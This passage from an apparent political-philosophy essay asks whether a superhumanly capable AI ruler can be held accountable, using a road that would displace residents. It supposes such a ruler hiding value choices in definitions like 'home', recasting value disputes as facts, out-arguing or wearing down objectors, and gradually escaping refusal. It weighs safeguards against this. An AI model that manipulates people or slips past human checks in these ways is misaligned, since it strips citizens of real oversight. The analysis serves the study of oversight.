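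This is the best account of why the residents deserve a say, but it doesn't guarantee that they will keep their homes. The 10,000 people who would breathe cleaner air outnumber them by 50 to one and could vote for a weight of 1. Christiano sets limits on what a majority may do, including basic liberal rights and an economic minimum for everyone. Those limits would protect the 20 people who would end up with nowhere to live, but might not protect someone who has to exchange a house she loves for one that is just as good on paper.

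Aims are also hard to separate from means when the definition of a word contains some of each. If the citizens decide how much weight to give a home and the ruler decides what counts as losing one, the ruler can still get the result it wants. The citizens would have to settle the important definitions too, preferably before they knew where the road would run. The National Research Council's Red Book gave agencies similar advice, but a city can't foresee every word that a future dispute will depend on.

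Christiano relies on four checks to keep experts faithful to the aims citizens choose. Some experts share the citizens' outlook, rival experts watch one another, and those who cheat or blunder lose their positions. The fourth check, which he calls overlapping understanding, is a chain of people who each understand part of what the next one knows. An economist can explain a theory to a policy analyst, who can explain most of it to a politician or journalist, who can explain enough of it to voters. Prijić-Samaržija worries that this may still leave citizens trusting blindly, and wants them to have their own evidence that the experts are reliable.

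If a ruler's abilities far exceed those of humans, the chain may have no human at the top. Rost distinguishes reasoning that is merely opaque, which researchers might learn to inspect, from reasoning that no human mind could follow even with full access to it. A patient reader can follow a long legal judgment because she thinks in much the same way as the judge. Rost argues that political theory has always taken such similarity for granted. Even if a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its officials and replace them. But if the gap in ability is large enough, people can't properly evaluate the ruler's explanations, answers or performance, so these checks fail together.

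Writing in 2016 about much less capable systems, the legal scholar John Danaher adapted Estlund's objection to rule by experts. He argued that rule by algorithm, or "algocracy", threatens the legitimacy of public decisions because people can't take part in processes they don't understand. He considered both resisting and accommodating such systems, and thought neither was likely to work unless we gave up other things we value.

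Rost and Danaher are persuasive about the ruler's forecasts, but their worry applies less to its weights. A resident may be unable to understand how the ruler calculated 500 life-years, but she needs no special ability to understand the question of whether 18 days for each of 10,000 people is worth her home and 199 others. If the ruler says that its reasons for a low weight are beyond her, she has fair grounds to refuse the weight, because the people of the city can hardly call a comparison their own if none of them can understand it.

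### A ruler that doesn't share its subjects' outlook

The entanglement of fact and value makes it easier to recast a value dispute as a factual one. "Home", "serious" and "displaced" each combine description with evaluation, so a ruler can announce that the road will cause "no serious displacement" and make a judgment sound like a finding. But if McDowell was right that an outsider can't predict how people will use a word like "cruel" without understanding what they object to, a ruler that doesn't understand why people mind losing their homes may misapply their words. It would then be worse than its challengers at judging whether the displacement is serious, even though it claims to have settled that question.

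The obvious reply is a version of Hare's with much more data: the ruler can learn how people use the word "home" by studying millions of conversations, without caring about homes itself. It might well predict what people would say about ordinary cases better than their own neighbours could. But suppose it offers something new, to rebuild the whole street five miles away, brick for brick, and move everyone together. The residents may have to think about whether they have lost their homes, and some may change their minds as they talk. There is no settled usage for the ruler to predict, and if it announces an answer before they reach one, it is taking part in their argument rather than reporting the result.

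This doesn't guarantee that challengers are protected from the ruler's arguments. Williams thought that an observer could grasp the point of such a word in imagination without sharing the value, and a superior reasoner may be very good at imagining it. But a ruler that understood the residents so well would also understand why a narrow definition of "losing a home" leaves out what they are complaining about, so it could no longer say that it had misunderstood them.

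### Safeguards

A city could require the ruler to publish its weights. To approve the road, the ruler would have to state that it values a home at no more than 2.5 life-years, and people could then dispute that number. They could also compare decisions. Suppose that last year the ruler rejected a plan that would have saved 900 life-years in exchange for 200 homes in a richer district. It must have valued each of those homes at 4.5 life-years or more, so people could ask why the homes on this route are worth less. But publishing the weights wouldn't reveal the values built into definitions and measures. A ruler could publish a generous weight of 6 and apply it only to the 50 people with no comparable housing. It is also better at inventing reasons why two cases differ than its challengers are at testing those reasons.

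People could have the right to object on values alone. A resident could say, "I accept all your figures, but I reject how you weigh them," and the ruler would have to answer without repeating the figures. Jeffery Lee, who had to prove a medical case before judges would weigh his moral objection to nitrogen, had no such right. But anyone can reject any weighting, so somebody must still decide which objections succeed. People might also use the procedure to protect false beliefs from correction, for example by calling a mistaken fear about the road a matter of principle. Requiring objectors to accept the ruler's findings for the purpose of the objection would prevent some of this, though it would be unfair when the findings were wrong.

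The residents, or an elected assembly, could have the power to veto the plan. This would be the most direct protection against a ruler that wins every argument, because they wouldn't need to win one to use it. But a veto would also block good plans. A small group could hold out for an enormous payment while 10,000 people went on breathing lorry fumes. Vetoes also favour whoever benefits from the way things are.

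A veto can also be weaker than it looks. Rost describes a European Union procedure that lets national parliaments object to draft laws. In 2012 twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on the right to collective action, and the European Commission withdrew it. The Commission could have kept the proposal, however, and it said it had withdrawn it because governments didn't support it. Even a binding veto works only if people are willing to use it. After a ruler has been right about a hundred forecasts, voters may, for sensible reasons each time, hand it more and more decisions until hardly anyone remembers how to refuse.

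Challengers could have independent AI advocates as capable as the ruler. A value dispute is easiest to recast as a factual one when one side can't see what has happened, and a good advocate would notice at once that 150 people had dropped out of the calculation. Rost thinks several systems with different objectives might check one another better than people could check a single one. But the advocates may share the ruler's blind spots, particularly if the same company trained them on the same data. An advocate also reasons better than its client. It could persuade her that she wants compensation when she wants to stay, and she could resist it no better than she could resist the ruler. It would be safer to limit the advocate to finding hidden weights and doubtful definitions, and to let the client say what she wants.

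Finally, the law could put the burden of proof on the ruler. If this means that the ruler must prove its weights correct, it can never act, because nobody can prove that a home counts for less than 2.5 years of life. If the ruler must prove only its facts, it will do so easily and the residents will be no better off. A more useful rule would apply when the ruler claims that a challenge to its values rests on a mistake. The ruler would have to identify the false belief, show that the challenger holds it, and let her say whether she still objects once she knows the truth. Until then, her challenge would stand as a disagreement about values, for the citizens or their representatives to decide. The ruler could still talk her out of the objection, and there might be no way to tell whether it had informed her or worn her down.
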